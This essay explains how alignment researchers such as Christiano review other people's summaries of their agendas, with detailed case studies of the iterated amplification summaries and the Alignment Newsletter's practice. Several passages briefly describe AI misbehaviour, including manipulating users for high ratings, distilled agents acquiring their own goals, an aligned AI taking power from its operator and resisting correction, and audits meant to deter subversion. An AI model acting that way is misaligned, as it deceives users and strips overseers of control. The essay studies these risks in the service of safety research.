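# How authors review and approve other people's summaries of alignment agendas

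## Alignment agendas and the people who explain them

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to, including systems that may come to outperform the people in charge of them. They organise much of this work into agendas. *Research Agendas*, a wiki page on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers, describes agendas as laying out the areas that people work on or would like others to work on. In practice, an agenda is a research programme with assumptions about what powerful AI will be like, methods for making it safe, and unsolved problems.

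The researcher who came up with an agenda is its originator. Anyone else who writes a summary of it is an explainer. Explainers often send their summary to the originator to check its accuracy. The summary has a sign-off if the originator replies that it is acceptable, or if the explainer reports such a reply.

Summaries by outsiders are common in this field. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Larsen and Lifland, 2022) lists six earlier overviews and adds another. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research, summarised hundreds of papers and posts.

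### Why outsiders do the explaining

Part of the reason is where alignment researchers publish. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 707 preprints and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated site for researchers, along with 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites, 582 wiki entries, and 494 transcripts of talks and interviews. Researchers also share ideas through half-public manuscripts and instant messages, which fall outside any such collection. Kirchner and colleagues attribute this spread to a wish to exchange ideas quickly, and they think it makes the field harder for newcomers, who have no coherent overview to start from.

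A single agenda can sprawl in the same way. Most of the well-documented cases of author review concern the work of Paul Christiano, who developed an agenda called iterated amplification in the 2010s, partly at the AI company OpenAI. *Iterated Amplification*, the guide he compiled, has 22 posts and a preface. Four of its core posts describe variants of one idea from different perspectives, and Christiano advises readers to concentrate on whichever they find clearest and skim the others. He adds that the intuitions behind the scheme may matter more than the scheme itself, though they are "considerably more informal". Anyone explaining the agenda therefore has to decide which version to summarise and how much weight to give to intuitions that Christiano never made precise.

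Some terms also changed meaning. *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (Wei Dai, 2019) covers terms that had misled careful readers, starting with "alignment". Christiano had begun to use the word for a narrower problem than other people did. He later settled on "intent alignment", meaning that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants, but sometimes still shortened it to "alignment". He used "short-term preferences" to mean what a person would want to happen in the near term after thinking about it for a long time, with help, although the phrase sounds like whatever the person wants at the moment. Wei Dai had to link most entries to separate discussions, and admitted to a strong feeling of having heard one of Christiano's clarifications before, without being able to remember when.

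Christiano also revised his own terms. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he says that he should have defended corrigibility (explained below) rather than "benignity" in several earlier arguments. A summary could therefore match one of his posts exactly and still misstate what he thought by the time the summary appeared.

In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano (2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to alignment was doomed. He warned entrants that the contest would not be fair because his ideas "have not been articulated clearly". He expected to have little time for most objections and hoped for a broader discussion that included other proponents. He gave $2,000 of the money to a post that he classed as summary or clarification rather than a new observation.

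In *Call For Distillers*, Wentworth (2022) argues that many alignment researchers write up their ideas badly, and that even the better writers spend a lot of time on it. One of his own posts came out about two months after he had worked out the rough mathematics. He wanted more "distillers", the forum's word for explainers, and described two kinds. An independent distiller works from what other researchers have published. An adjunct distiller works directly with a researcher or small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking. An adjunct can check a doubtful point in conversation, which is easier than getting a busy stranger to read a draft, as an independent distiller has to do.

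Looking back on Wentworth's appeal some time later, one reader found a few of the resulting pieces great and many mediocre. People often write summaries to help themselves understand something, so many explainers are still learning the agenda while they explain it. People also continue to write about older agendas. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, returned to Christiano's work of the 2010s to salvage one idea from it, while rejecting the training scheme around that idea.

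### Iterated amplification

The agenda starts from a problem of supervision. Training an AI system on a task requires someone or something that can tell good performance from bad. People can do this for labelling photographs, but they cannot do it well for economic policy or the security of a large computer network. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call such tasks "beyond human scale" in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Trainers could instead use something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a capable system might then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

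Iterated amplification builds the missing training signal out of smaller pieces. Take a human expert H and an AI agent X. Faced with a hard question, H thinks of a useful subquestion, gives it to a copy of X, reads the answer, asks another, and finally combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. This is the amplification step, and Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the team made up of H and the copies of X. In the distillation step, X learns to give directly the answers that the team reached slowly. (The word has nothing to do with Wentworth's distillers.) The improved X then serves as the helper in the next round:

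X_next = Distil(Amplify^H(X))

At first X answers at random, so H ignores it and X learns from H alone. Suppose H always asks ten subquestions and distillation is perfect. The first trained X can then do the work of one H. The second can do the work of 11, because H has ten helpers. The third can do the work of 111, and the sixth the work of 111,111. Real distillation loses some ability each time, so the scheme makes progress only if amplification adds more ability than distillation removes.

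The title of Cotra's (2018) summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, gave the agenda its usual abbreviation, IDA. Cotra uses the example of a personal assistant. The human has one copy of the AI find a time for a client's meetings, another choose lunch, and another balance the budget, and makes better decisions with their help than alone. Cotra also compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by using its own move-predictor many times to search for better moves, then training the predictor to guess what the search would find. The rules of Go determine who won, whereas the only standard in IDA is the human's way of dividing up questions and combining the answers.

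That standard is why safety depends on every step. The hoped-for argument resembles a proof by induction. H is on the operator's side by assumption. If a team built from aligned members is itself aligned, and an agent trained on an aligned team is aligned too, then so is every X in the series. Either step can fail. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) gives an example of the first step failing, in which one group of well-meaning agents decides to raise YouTube's revenue by raising the number of views, and a second group raises the number by counting every view three times. In the second step, distillation may drop something that H cares about or produce an agent with a goal of its own. The damaged agent then helps to train its successor. Even a small risk in each round adds up. If each round independently had a 99% chance of going right, a hundred rounds would all go right only about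 37% of the time.

Christiano's answer to this accumulation of errors is corrigibility, the disposition of an AI system to accept correction and keep its operators in control. A corrigible agent helps people find out whether they built the right AI and fix it if they did not. Even if it is slightly wrong about what they want, it can work out that they would prefer it to be more accurate, so it helps them correct it. Christiano concludes that developers only need to get close enough for this tendency to take over, and he calls this a "broad basin of attraction". He compares successive AI systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, who drift back to the middle, rather than on a balance beam, as others imagine them. A growing team's values may wander during amplification, but the team will keep trying to correct them as long as it stays corrigible. Each round of the induction therefore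 has to preserve corrigibility.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. X learned almost as fast as a system trained on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions, while the other system needed tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program played the part of H, and the paper acknowledges that the experiments did not test whether people can break real problems into pieces. Christiano called his case for corrigibility "not at all formal", and when he announced his prize, he listed possible fatal flaws, including that corrigibility might be incoherent, too hard to learn, or lost during amplification. An accurate summary has to present the method as a hope and convey the right amount of confidence in it, which is harder than describing a result.

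People who explain an agenda also have to keep up with its details. An outsider could read widely about IDA and still get two of them wrong. Summaries often present distillation as supervised learning, in which a system copies given answers, and the 2018 experiments did use that method. But according to Wei Dai, by 2019 Christiano and others working on IDA usually had in mind reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and learns from rewards. The second detail is how capable the first trained assistant is. Cotra assumes that it has nearly human-level abilities. A reader commenting under Wei Dai's list had once thought so too, but had since learned to expect an agent better than people at some things and worse at others.

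### How a summary gets checked

The obvious remedy is to ask the originator to review the summary, which takes several steps. The explainer sends the originator a draft or posts it where the originator may come across it. The originator has to receive the draft, read some or all of it, notice any problems, including important omissions, and report them. The explainer then revises the text, sometimes over several rounds, and may or may not tell the reader about the outcome.

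Suppose a 2019 draft describes distillation as supervised learning, which no longer fits Christiano's thinking. Before the explainer can fix it, Christiano has to read that far, notice the mismatch, and decide that it is worth a comment. He could easily miss it if the sentence would have been fine a year earlier. The explainer then has to understand the comment and rewrite the passage, along with any later passage that relied on it.

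Summaries often don't indicate whether the originator saw the text. Some explainers thank reviewers in the acknowledgements. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, thanks ten people, including Christiano, for comments and feedback, but doesn't say what any of them commented on. Zhu's FAQ includes a note that Christiano has no major disagreements with it. Nguyen (2020), in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, prints Christiano's remarks beside the passages they concern. An originator can also publish the summary on his own site, as Christiano did with Cotra's, which appeared as a guest post and later became part of his sequence. The Alignment Newsletter had a different routine and showed many authors a planned summary before the issue went out.

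### Fidelity, non-objection and the Ideological Turing Test

An everyday example can separate three ideas that are easy to confuse. Maria owns a bakery on a street where the council wants to build a bicycle lane. She opposes the lane because it would remove the bay where her flour is delivered, and she would support it if the bay stayed. She can't come to the residents' meeting, so her neighbour Tom offers to speak for her and texts her what he plans to say: "Maria is against the lane because her customers need parking." She replies with a thumbs-up.

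Fidelity is how well a summary conveys the originator's view to its audience. Tom's summary has low fidelity because the residents will wrongly think that Maria worries about customers' cars and would fight any bicycle lane.

Non-objection means that the originator raised no complaint, whatever the reason. Maria raised none, perhaps because she read the text while people were queuing at the counter, thought it was close enough for a residents' meeting, or didn't want to seem ungrateful. Her thumbs-up is also a sign-off, since it tells Tom that his version is acceptable.

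The Ideological Turing Test checks whether someone can state a view so that the people who hold it accept the statement as their own. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it on Econlib (2011) after another economist, Paul Krugman, claimed that liberals can explain conservative opinions but conservatives cannot explain liberal ones. To test this claim, Caplan, a libertarian, suggested joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. LessWrong's entry on the subject, *Ideological Turing Tests* by Multicore, likewise describes an exercise in pretending to hold an opposing ideology so well that observers cannot reliably spot the pretender.

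To take the test, Tom would join a chat with five shopkeepers who share Maria's view and answer questions from other shopkeepers who share it. He might last a few minutes talking about parking, but he wouldn't know to say "a loading bay" when somebody asked what change to the plan would win him over.

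## Three explanations of Christiano's agenda and how he reviewed them

Between March 2018 and August 2020, three people published long explanations of iterated amplification. Christiano was involved in all three, but readers learned much more about his role in some than in others. He published Ajeya Cotra's summary as a guest post on his blog, asked Alex Zhu to correct drafts of an FAQ, and commented on part of Chi Nguyen's summary.

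| | What Christiano did | What readers learned about it |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's summary | Published it on his blog, then included it in his own sequence | Nothing from the text itself; in a comment elsewhere he called one paragraph "problematic" |
| Zhu's FAQ | Answered Zhu's questions and asked for corrections to drafts | A note that he had no major disagreements, and that earlier drafts had contained serious errors |
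| Nguyen's summary | Commented on roughly the first two fifths | The comments themselves, word for word, with a warning not to take them as endorsement |

### Cotra's guest post

Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had published her summary by 5 March 2018. That day the LessWrong user habryka (2018), in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*, recommended it as "very understandable and quite compelling" and asked her and Christiano for permission to repost it in full. Eleven days later Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a critique of Christiano's approach. MIRI (2018) published the critique in May, and its first lines name two descriptions of that approach, Cotra's summary and an older post by Christiano called "ALBA".

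So people who wanted to argue with Christiano were arguing partly with Cotra's wording, and they couldn't tell from her text how closely he had checked it. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* opens with the announcement of a guest post about his scheme, and it has no acknowledgements, endorsement or disclaimer. The only evidence of his approval was the web address, which showed that he hosted the post. Few people would host a description of their own ideas that they thought badly wrong, but he might have gone over every sentence or just read it once and liked it.

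Christiano published his own sequence of posts in October 2018 and put Cotra's summary first in the section on the scheme itself, ahead of his post "Benign model-free RL". He didn't comment separately on her post in his introduction to that section.

Christiano had been more specific in a discussion under Zhu's FAQ, before her post reappeared in the sequence. A reader, Vladimir Slepnev, had objected that the first assistants in Christiano's plan already required something close to uploading, which means copying a human mind onto a computer. If researchers could do that, he argued, a trusted team of fast uploads could prevent dangerous AI on its own, leaving little need for the later rounds of amplification. Christiano replied that the first step only required training a model by reinforcement learning, perhaps with some imitation, and that the result would be better than people at some things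 and worse at others.

Slepnev then quoted Cotra, who wrote in her list of the scheme's requirements that distillation should produce an agent that "behaves as H would have behaved", without "losing important aspects of what H values". Such an agent does sound a lot like an upload of H.

Christiano agreed that the first phrase seemed "wrong/sloppy". He explained that he meant H's intelligence as a rough upper limit on the agent's, and that people often describe an imitation learner as doing what the expert would do without meaning a perfect copy. He said the agent would try to help H get what H wants, whatever that turned out to be, without containing most of H's values itself. He thought the body of her post was "mostly fine" but this paragraph was "problematic", and he said he would probably correct it.

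He doesn't seem to have done so. A reader later compared the blog and sequence versions of Cotra's summary and found the same wording in both, although the sequence version came out after the discussion. The reader also found it misleading that Cotra assumes the first assistant is nearly human-level. Cotra does add that no current system could learn so much by imitation, so she may have wanted a simple example. But someone new to the agenda couldn't tell that Christiano doesn't make that assumption.

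Understandably, the correction never happened. Christiano knew what the sentence was supposed to mean, thought the rest was mostly fine, and had other things to do. But Slepnev saw the sentence as support for an objection to the entire plan. The originator of an agenda can't easily judge how much harm a loose phrase will do, because he fills in the right meaning without noticing.

The summary also had a gap that a search for false sentences would miss. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu recommends Cotra's post as an introduction but later warns against thinking that the agenda consists entirely of amplification and distillation by imitation, which a reader could easily conclude from the post. Zhu accepts that this view captures how the assistant's abilities grow, but it leaves out most of what is supposed to keep the assistant safe. The trainers also question each new agent about why it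 acted as it did. The amplified team, which is stronger than the agent in training, thoroughly audits a random selection of its answers and severely punishes any sign of subversion. Zhu compares this to tax inspections, which can deter people who would probably get away with cheating. Cotra requires distillation to preserve alignment but leaves the method open. That isn't an error in a high-level outline, but her readers don't learn how Christiano expected to preserve alignment.

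### Zhu's FAQ and its endorsement note

Zhu posted the FAQ in July 2018, after being "very confused" about the agenda, comparing notes with other confused people, and "clarifying with Paul many times over". Zhu described the contents as "my own views of Paul's views" and thanked Christiano and five other people for suggestions and feedback.

In a comment, Yudkowsky asked how far Christiano endorsed the FAQ and said that he didn't want to put huge amounts of effort into arguing with it until he knew. His caution makes sense, because a critic can spend a week refuting an explainer's version only for the originator to reply that he never held that view. Yudkowsky did sketch where he thought the disagreement lay, and Christiano replied at length, saying that one part of the sketch responded to a misreading of his proposal.

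Another reader then pointed out that Zhu had added a note near the top of the FAQ. According to the note, Christiano had no "major disagreements with anything expressed in this FAQ". He might have put many small points differently, but "he endorses this as a reasonable representation of his views". Earlier drafts "did contain serious errors he asked to have corrected".

The remark about the drafts is the most informative part because Christiano must have read at least some of the text closely to ask for corrections, whereas a busy person can report no major disagreements after only skimming. It also shows that he was willing to object, which makes his later approval stronger evidence than approval from someone who had never objected. It is discouraging, though, that Zhu made serious errors in writing the agenda down even after talking it through with Christiano many times. Explainers who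 never spoke to Christiano probably did worse.

Zhu doesn't describe the errors, so readers who had picked up the same misconceptions elsewhere couldn't use the note to identify them. Zhu also doesn't say how many drafts Christiano saw, or whether he reread the whole text after the changes. The note is Zhu's report of what Christiano thought, but Christiano was active in the comments below it and could easily have contradicted it.

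Someone following the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano observed that most of the progress came from "Paul vetoing Eliezer's interpretations". This reader expected such progress to be slow, because there are many more wrong interpretations than right ones and each veto removes only one. When the originator of an agenda rejects a sentence in a draft summary, the explainer likewise still has to find the right one and may need several tries.

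#### What Zhu still did not understand

Christiano's approval also covered two passages that Zhu admitted not fully understanding. Both concern HCH, a recursive abbreviation for "human consulting HCH". Zhu asks the reader to imagine a man called Hugh with a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano uses this setup as a model of what a person could work out with unlimited time and help.

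HCH has two versions. In weak HCH, the copies can only pass questions down and answers back up. In strong HCH, they can also talk to each other directly and write to a shared memory. Zhu notes that most people have the weak version in mind, but Christiano had come to mean the strong version whenever he wrote "HCH". An outsider would have trouble learning this from the published posts, and a critic could easily attack the weak version without realizing that Christiano no longer proposed it.

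One question in the FAQ is what kinds of thinking the trained assistants will be capable of. Zhu answers that they should think roughly in ways that an HCH would approve of, but is "still confused" about this main claim, including the sense in which an HCH approves of an agent's thinking and what this implies about the agent's abilities. A later question is how the HCH of someone who had never learned calculus could design a rocket. Zhu suggests that the copies could build up knowledge in the shared memory, each doing a small job like an ant in a colony, but is also "somewhat confused" about the details.

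Christiano could easily approve both passages, since the claim about HCH may be correct and Zhu's report of being confused certainly was. But the explanation stops where a reader would want more. One reader had assumed that HCH used copies of a human while amplification used trained assistants. After reading in the FAQ that HCH should not be pictured with humans in the boxes, the reader was still asking how HCH and amplification differed.

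#### Was "substantially assist" too modest?

Another commenter thought the FAQ undersold Christiano's ambitions. Zhu describes the goal as a tool that will "safely and substantially assist its operators", but the commenter understood Christiano to be aiming for aligned systems at least 90% as efficient as their unaligned competitors at any objective.

The two goals can differ greatly. Suppose an unaligned AI can do 100 units of work a day and an aligned one can do 30. The aligned AI would still be an enormous help to anyone who used it. But a company that relied on it would lose to a less careful rival, so companies would be under pressure to switch to the unaligned one. If the aligned AI could do 90 units, that pressure would be much weaker.

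Zhu did include this. The first sentence about the goal calls for assistants that are "competitive with unaligned AGI alternatives" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's). The phrase about substantial assistance comes just after, in a passage denying that the agenda would solve every problem people care about, such as preventing nuclear war. It is a fair description in that context, but on its own it sets the bar too low. A comment Christiano made on Nguyen's draft two years later confirms this. He described aligned AIs that "may not be competitive" but can still help people in important ways, and he was describing what Nguyen had called a partial success. Zhu's wording could well be one of the many small points that Christiano would have put differently, but the note doesn't list them.

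#### What happened to the FAQ afterwards

One later reader of *Paul's research agenda FAQ* wrote that it was the first time they had felt they understood the agenda "in its entirety", and called it a major factor in their eventually coming to work on the agenda. Their feeling of understanding is weak evidence that the FAQ described the agenda accurately, because people can feel that they understand something they have got wrong. Their later work is better evidence, because someone who works on an agenda has to use their understanding of it and will probably run into any serious misconceptions.

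Before releasing his sequence, Christiano listed the FAQ as an appendix under Zhu's name, but the published version has no appendix. It does include Cotra's post, even though he had called one of its paragraphs problematic. He had asked for serious errors in the FAQ to be corrected, but we can't infer much from its omission, because two of his own posts were also dropped from the list.

### Nguyen's summary, with Christiano's comments left in

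Nguyen knew much less about the subject at the start, having no background in machine learning, computer science or AI safety. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* took about four weeks of a summer fellowship in 2019 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Nguyen planned to restructure and correct the text, but hadn't got round to it a year later and published it as it was. Christiano had read the first third to a half in the summer of 2019, and Nguyen inserted his comments word for word, apologising that this made the text harder to read.

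Nguyen had also decided to be "wrong rather than vague", which is a good policy for a text that somebody else will check. A reviewer can let a vague sentence pass because it might mean the right thing, but is more likely to say clearly whether a definite one is right.

Christiano made 18 comments. One covers two separate points, so the table below sorts 19 remarks by their main complaint. A few could reasonably go in another row.

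| Main complaint | Remarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claim | 4 | Nguyen wrote that an AI would have to carry out the process of amplification and distillation; ordinary programs can do it |
| Wrong scope | 7 | Nguyen tied the agenda to self-play, in which a system learns by playing against itself; Christiano wants to compete with deep learning in general |
| Wrong emphasis or wording | 7 | Nguyen credited Christiano with arguing that the method could be very powerful; he thought others already had this covered |
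| Suggested cut | 1 | Nguyen gave a reason why an approval-seeking AI would ask about its user's preferences; Christiano didn't quite see it that way |

Only four remarks reject a claim outright. Fourteen concern scope, emphasis or wording, and in two of those Christiano begins by agreeing that the sentence is true or accurate. A reader who checked Nguyen's sentences against Christiano's posts would catch some of these problems, but would struggle to learn from the posts that Christiano considered a true statement beside the point.

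#### How long iteration takes

Nguyen wrote that iteration could take "years, decades or even millennia", or only seconds. Christiano replied that it should run in parallel with training, "so it takes exactly as long as ML [machine learning] training".

Nguyen seems to have imagined a finished AI system that keeps upgrading itself. On that view, it is unclear how fast the upgrades would come, and Nguyen worries that somebody might invent a better training method in the meantime. In Christiano's scheme, the rounds of improvement are the training itself, so they end when training ends. The agent learns from the amplified team while its own improved versions join that team.

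Five more comments address the same misconception. Nguyen described the system as improving until it became the strongest AI possible, and Christiano limited this to the best AI that developers could train with the available data, computing power and methods. He expected many systems with narrower skills rather than the single one Nguyen had described. He explained that amplification and distillation are programs that anyone can run repeatedly, without an AI in charge of the process. He found "self-improving" confusing because AI safety researchers normally use it for something else, and he didn't think that an AI finding better ways to amplify and distil was a special form of self-improvement. Almost a third of his remarks therefore go back to one misconception, which Nguyen could have kept even after fixing each sentence separately.

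#### Mistakes and intentions

Nguyen described the agenda as a search for an AI design that, among other things, "doesn't make catastrophic mistakes". Christiano answered that it isn't really intended to prevent such mistakes, "just to avoid intentional catastrophic actions".

In Nguyen's example, a user asks an AI to paint a wall and would like it blue. An AI with the right intentions tries to paint the wall whatever colour the user wants, though it may guess the colour wrong. Nguyen then gives two mistakes that a reasonably competent AI should not make. In one, it fails to paint and knocks the house down. In the other, it paints the wall perfectly and plants a bomb. Christiano distinguishes bad intentions from incompetence. His agenda is supposed to rule out an AI that would plant a bomb on purpose. An AI that meant well and demolished the house would be dangerously incompetent, which also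 needs solving but is not the problem he was working on.

Zhu had made this point two years earlier, writing that the aim was only for the assistant to "avoid trying to lead us to a catastrophic outcome". Nguyen listed Zhu's FAQ among the main resources on the agenda. A diligent reader therefore misunderstood the aim despite having an approved summary that stated it correctly.

Later in the document, Nguyen again writes that a successful version of the agenda would solve both intent alignment and competence, so that the AI makes no catastrophic mistakes. Christiano had rejected this description of his goals near the start, but this time he didn't object. He only added that safety also depends on how people use the AI, since they can keep a well-meaning but clumsy system away from jobs where its failures would be catastrophic. A reader who took the lack of an objection for agreement would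 conclude that he accepted the description.

Nguyen gave readers conflicting advice about whether the review implied endorsement. Nguyen warned in the summary's introduction that Christiano's review "doesn't imply he endorses any part of this document". But when a reader asked in the comments where to find Christiano's current views on corrigibility, Nguyen suggested that one could perhaps assume Christiano endorsed whatever he hadn't commented on in the early part. The advice in the introduction is safer. Christiano also let pass the statement that IDA "stands for Iterated Amplification", and readers immediately noticed that this doesn't account for the D.

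#### "Though I may well have said it"

In a passage on corrigibility, Nguyen wrote that "Christiano's intuition (April 2018) is that corrigibility implies intent alignment", but not the reverse. On this view, any AI that keeps people in control must also be trying to do what they want. Nguyen then quoted Christiano describing an AI that pursues his long-term values so effectively that it takes power away from him in the short term. Christiano called such an AI aligned but not corrigible. The quotation supports the claim that intent alignment does not imply corrigibility, but has no bearing on whether corrigibility implies intent alignment.

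Christiano commented, "I don't really think this is true (though I may well have said it)." He added that the implication didn't matter much in either direction and that Nguyen could probably cut it. He said the points that mattered were that an intent-aligned AI will try to be corrigible if he wants it to be, that it will probably succeed if corrigibility is easy, and that corrigibility seems to be enough for a good outcome.

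A summary can accurately report what somebody wrote or what they now believe, and here the two may conflict. If Christiano did make the claim in April 2018, Nguyen reported it accurately. As a statement of what Christiano thought in 2020, it was wrong. Nguyen's sentence could be read either way, because it gives the 2018 date but uses the present tense. The comment leaves open whether Christiano changed his mind, put something loosely in 2018, or never made the claim, and he evidently wasn't sure himself.

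A reader deciding whether to work on the agenda needs Christiano's current view, while one trying to follow an argument from 2018 needs to know what he said then, including anything he has since dropped. If Nguyen had simply cut the sentence as Christiano suggested, the text would have matched Christiano's views better, but readers wouldn't have learned that his older writing might contain a claim he no longer accepted.

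Rejecting the claim also raised a question that he hadn't answered. One reader asked what an AI would look like if it were corrigible without being intent-aligned, and another offered a clear counterexample to the claim. In this example, a user wants an AI to act on its own best guesses and resist correction, perhaps so that other people can predict what it will do. An AI that knows this can't be both corrigible and intent-aligned, because accepting correction would mean ignoring what the user wants.

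The moderator who promoted the post on LessWrong found it more useful than a version in which Nguyen had got everything right would have been. Seeing Nguyen's interpretation next to Christiano's response helped the moderator find the correct reading. Readers of Zhu's FAQ couldn't make this comparison because they saw only the corrected text.

### What the unread part may contain

Christiano's last comment comes about two fifths of the way through Nguyen's main text. Nguyen told readers to treat it as the point where Christiano stopped reviewing, so that they wouldn't take the rest at face value.

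Christiano left 18 comments on the two fifths of the text he read, and that part contained four outright wrong claims. At the same rates, the other three fifths would have drawn about 27 more comments and contained six more wrong claims. He didn't comment less as he went along, since three of his comments come close together at the very end of the part he read. But the unread part covers different material. It includes a long explanation of how AlphaGo Zero plays Go, which probably needed little correction. It also includes the hardest parts of the agenda, such as HCH and the methods for keeping an amplified system reliable, where Nguyen was more likely to make mistakes.

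Some of the problems are visible without Christiano's help, because Nguyen repeats things that Christiano had already corrected. Christiano had commented that he didn't mean to define anything so general that it applied beyond machine learning. Soon after the last comment, Nguyen offers examples of amplification and distillation that include imitating a karate master and inventing dance moves. Nguyen also returns to the idea of an AI that runs its own upgrades, writing that a competitive system will probably have to be self-improving, "autonomously doing the amplification and distillation with itself". A section on how the agenda could fail lists three possibilities, one of which is an AI that is corrigible but not competent enough. This is a real danger, but by Christiano's account, the agenda was never meant to prevent it.

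Readers found other problems in the unread part. Nguyen claimed that HCH's abilities don't depend on how hard a task the human at the top could solve alone. One reader called this speculative and pointed out that Nguyen also relies on the human being above some threshold of ability. Nguyen replied that HCH does depend on the human's type of reasoning, though not on something like working memory, and acknowledged that this might be a misunderstanding. Another reader objected that Nguyen presented distillation as the step that saves computing power. As this reader understood it, amplification saves some too, because an agent learns faster from the amplified team's answers than from an unaided human's.

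A total of roughly 27 comments, including half a dozen clear errors, therefore looks plausible. Even a full review by Christiano would have left some passages unchecked, because much of the final section reports objections to the agenda from Yudkowsky and Wei Dai. Christiano could have told Nguyen whether the objections were any good, but only Yudkowsky and Wei Dai could have confirmed that Nguyen had understood them.

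Nguyen also disagrees with Cotra in a footnote to the part Christiano didn't read. Cotra called amplification "an interactive process directed by human decisions", which Nguyen took to mean that people will always be part of the amplified system. Nguyen expected that the AI would eventually have to carry out the steps alone or lose to faster competitors. Christiano's comments on the earlier pages could support either of them. His description of the two steps as programs that anyone can keep running favours Nguyen, but he also described the overseer as a team of humans and AIs, which favours Cotra. He published Cotra's version on his own blog, but that doesn't prove he agreed with it, because he also left a sentence there that he knew was misleading.

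## How the Alignment Newsletter checked summaries with authors

Cotra, Zhu and Nguyen each wrote one long summary of one agenda. The Alignment Newsletter covered several new papers and posts in a typical issue, so its editor, Rohin Shah, needed a quick way to check summaries with many different authors.

Shah started the newsletter as a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and described its origins in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019). Someone at a CHAI seminar suggested that members take turns finding new papers for each other. Shah offered to do it alone because he was already collecting and summarising papers for himself. After almost two months, he opened it to the public. The first public issue, on 9 April 2018, went to Shah and one test recipient, and the second had 141 subscribers.

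Two other researchers, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, began contributing summaries later that year. By September 2019 there were eight active summarisers, who could choose to be paid, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). Most of them eventually stopped, and by 2021 Shah was again writing most of the newsletter. Robert Miles recorded an audio version, *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, whose last episode, on issue 173, came out in July 2022.

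### What it cost and who relied on it

Each issue took Shah about 15 hours, and the other contributors added between two and five. He spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter in its first year, though he thought he would have spent about half of that time reading and summarising papers anyway. Author review therefore had to be quick. Half an hour of correspondence about each of the five research summaries in one 2021 issue would have added two and a half hours, or about a sixth of the time Shah was spending on an issue in 2019.

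The newsletter had 889 subscribers after a year. Shah estimated that only 100 to 200 of them would be researchers in AI safety and strategy, even if most such researchers had signed up. He gave newer figures in April 2021, in *Alignment newsletter three year retrospective*. The last row of the table below is calculated from the other rows.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
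| Share who opened a typical issue | Just over 50% | About 39% |
| People who opened it | About 450 | About 950 |
| Share who clicked on a link | 10–15% | About 4% |
| People who clicked on a link | About 90–130 | About 100 |

The number of people opening each issue had doubled, but the number clicking any link had hardly changed. By 2021, about nine in ten people who opened an issue clicked none of its links. Many probably knew a paper only from Shah's summary, though some may have found the papers elsewhere.

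Shah distinguished "advertisements", which state a paper's problem and results so that readers can decide whether to read it, from "explanations", which also convey its main insights so that readers don't have to read it. Over the years he wrote more explanations. These need more checking because they contain more claims that could be wrong, and their readers are less likely to notice the mistakes.

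Shah kept all the summaries in a public spreadsheet and advised readers to search it whenever they came across an interesting paper. He used it a couple of times a week, often to remind himself what he had thought of something. An author who approves a summary may later change their mind, as Christiano did about some of his terms, but the summary stays in the spreadsheet.

Despite the size of the audience, Shah heard very little back. Not counting one colleague he often talked to, someone commented on the newsletter's content about once every three or four weeks. On LessWrong, where Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018) lists every issue, 34 of the first 52 have no comments.

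Shah wasn't sure how to interpret the lack of criticism. Perhaps what he wrote was reasonable, since people on the internet are usually quick to point out mistakes. But readers might also be using the newsletter only to find papers, or he might be telling them things they already believed. He knew of few mistakes he had made in running the newsletter, but thought this was mainly because he got so little feedback. His caution was sensible, because most of the hundreds of people who had read his summaries without complaining hadn't read the papers. They couldn't have noticed a misrepresentation, though the papers' authors could if they saw the summary.

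### The editorial rule

Shah set out his editorial policy in issue 149, in 2021, after some readers asked him to clarify it. He presented it as his practice at the time, which he might change, rather than a commitment.

Each entry had a summary and often an opinion. Shah used the summary to say "things that the authors would agree with" and the opinion to give his own views, whether or not the authors shared them. This separation makes author review simpler, because an author can correct the summary without having to persuade Shah to change his opinion.

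But Shah didn't include everything the authors would agree with. He usually left out claims he thought were wrong, but included them if they were central to the article. He would then typically mention his disagreement in the opinion, unless he had already covered it in an earlier issue or it would take too long to explain.

The same issue contains an example of the exception, which covers a robotics paper by Zhangjie Cao, Minae Kwon and colleagues about retraining a robot for a new task. Suppose a robot has learned to walk past a person on the right, and its trainers want it to pass on the left. If they can only shift its path a little at a time, some of the paths in between will run straight into the person. The paper's core claim is that ordinary retraining can get stuck in the same way, because it makes small changes to the robot's neural network, which probably change its path only slightly.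 The paper recommends retraining the robot in a simulation without the penalty for crashing, then gradually restoring the penalty.

Shah's summary presents this reasoning without objection and leaves his doubts to the opinion, so readers can tell the paper's argument from his own view. In the opinion, he questioned whether small changes to a network must produce small changes in behaviour. He thought this plausible for small networks but less so for large ones, which might evaluate both routes and then select one. A slight change could then switch the selection from right to left.

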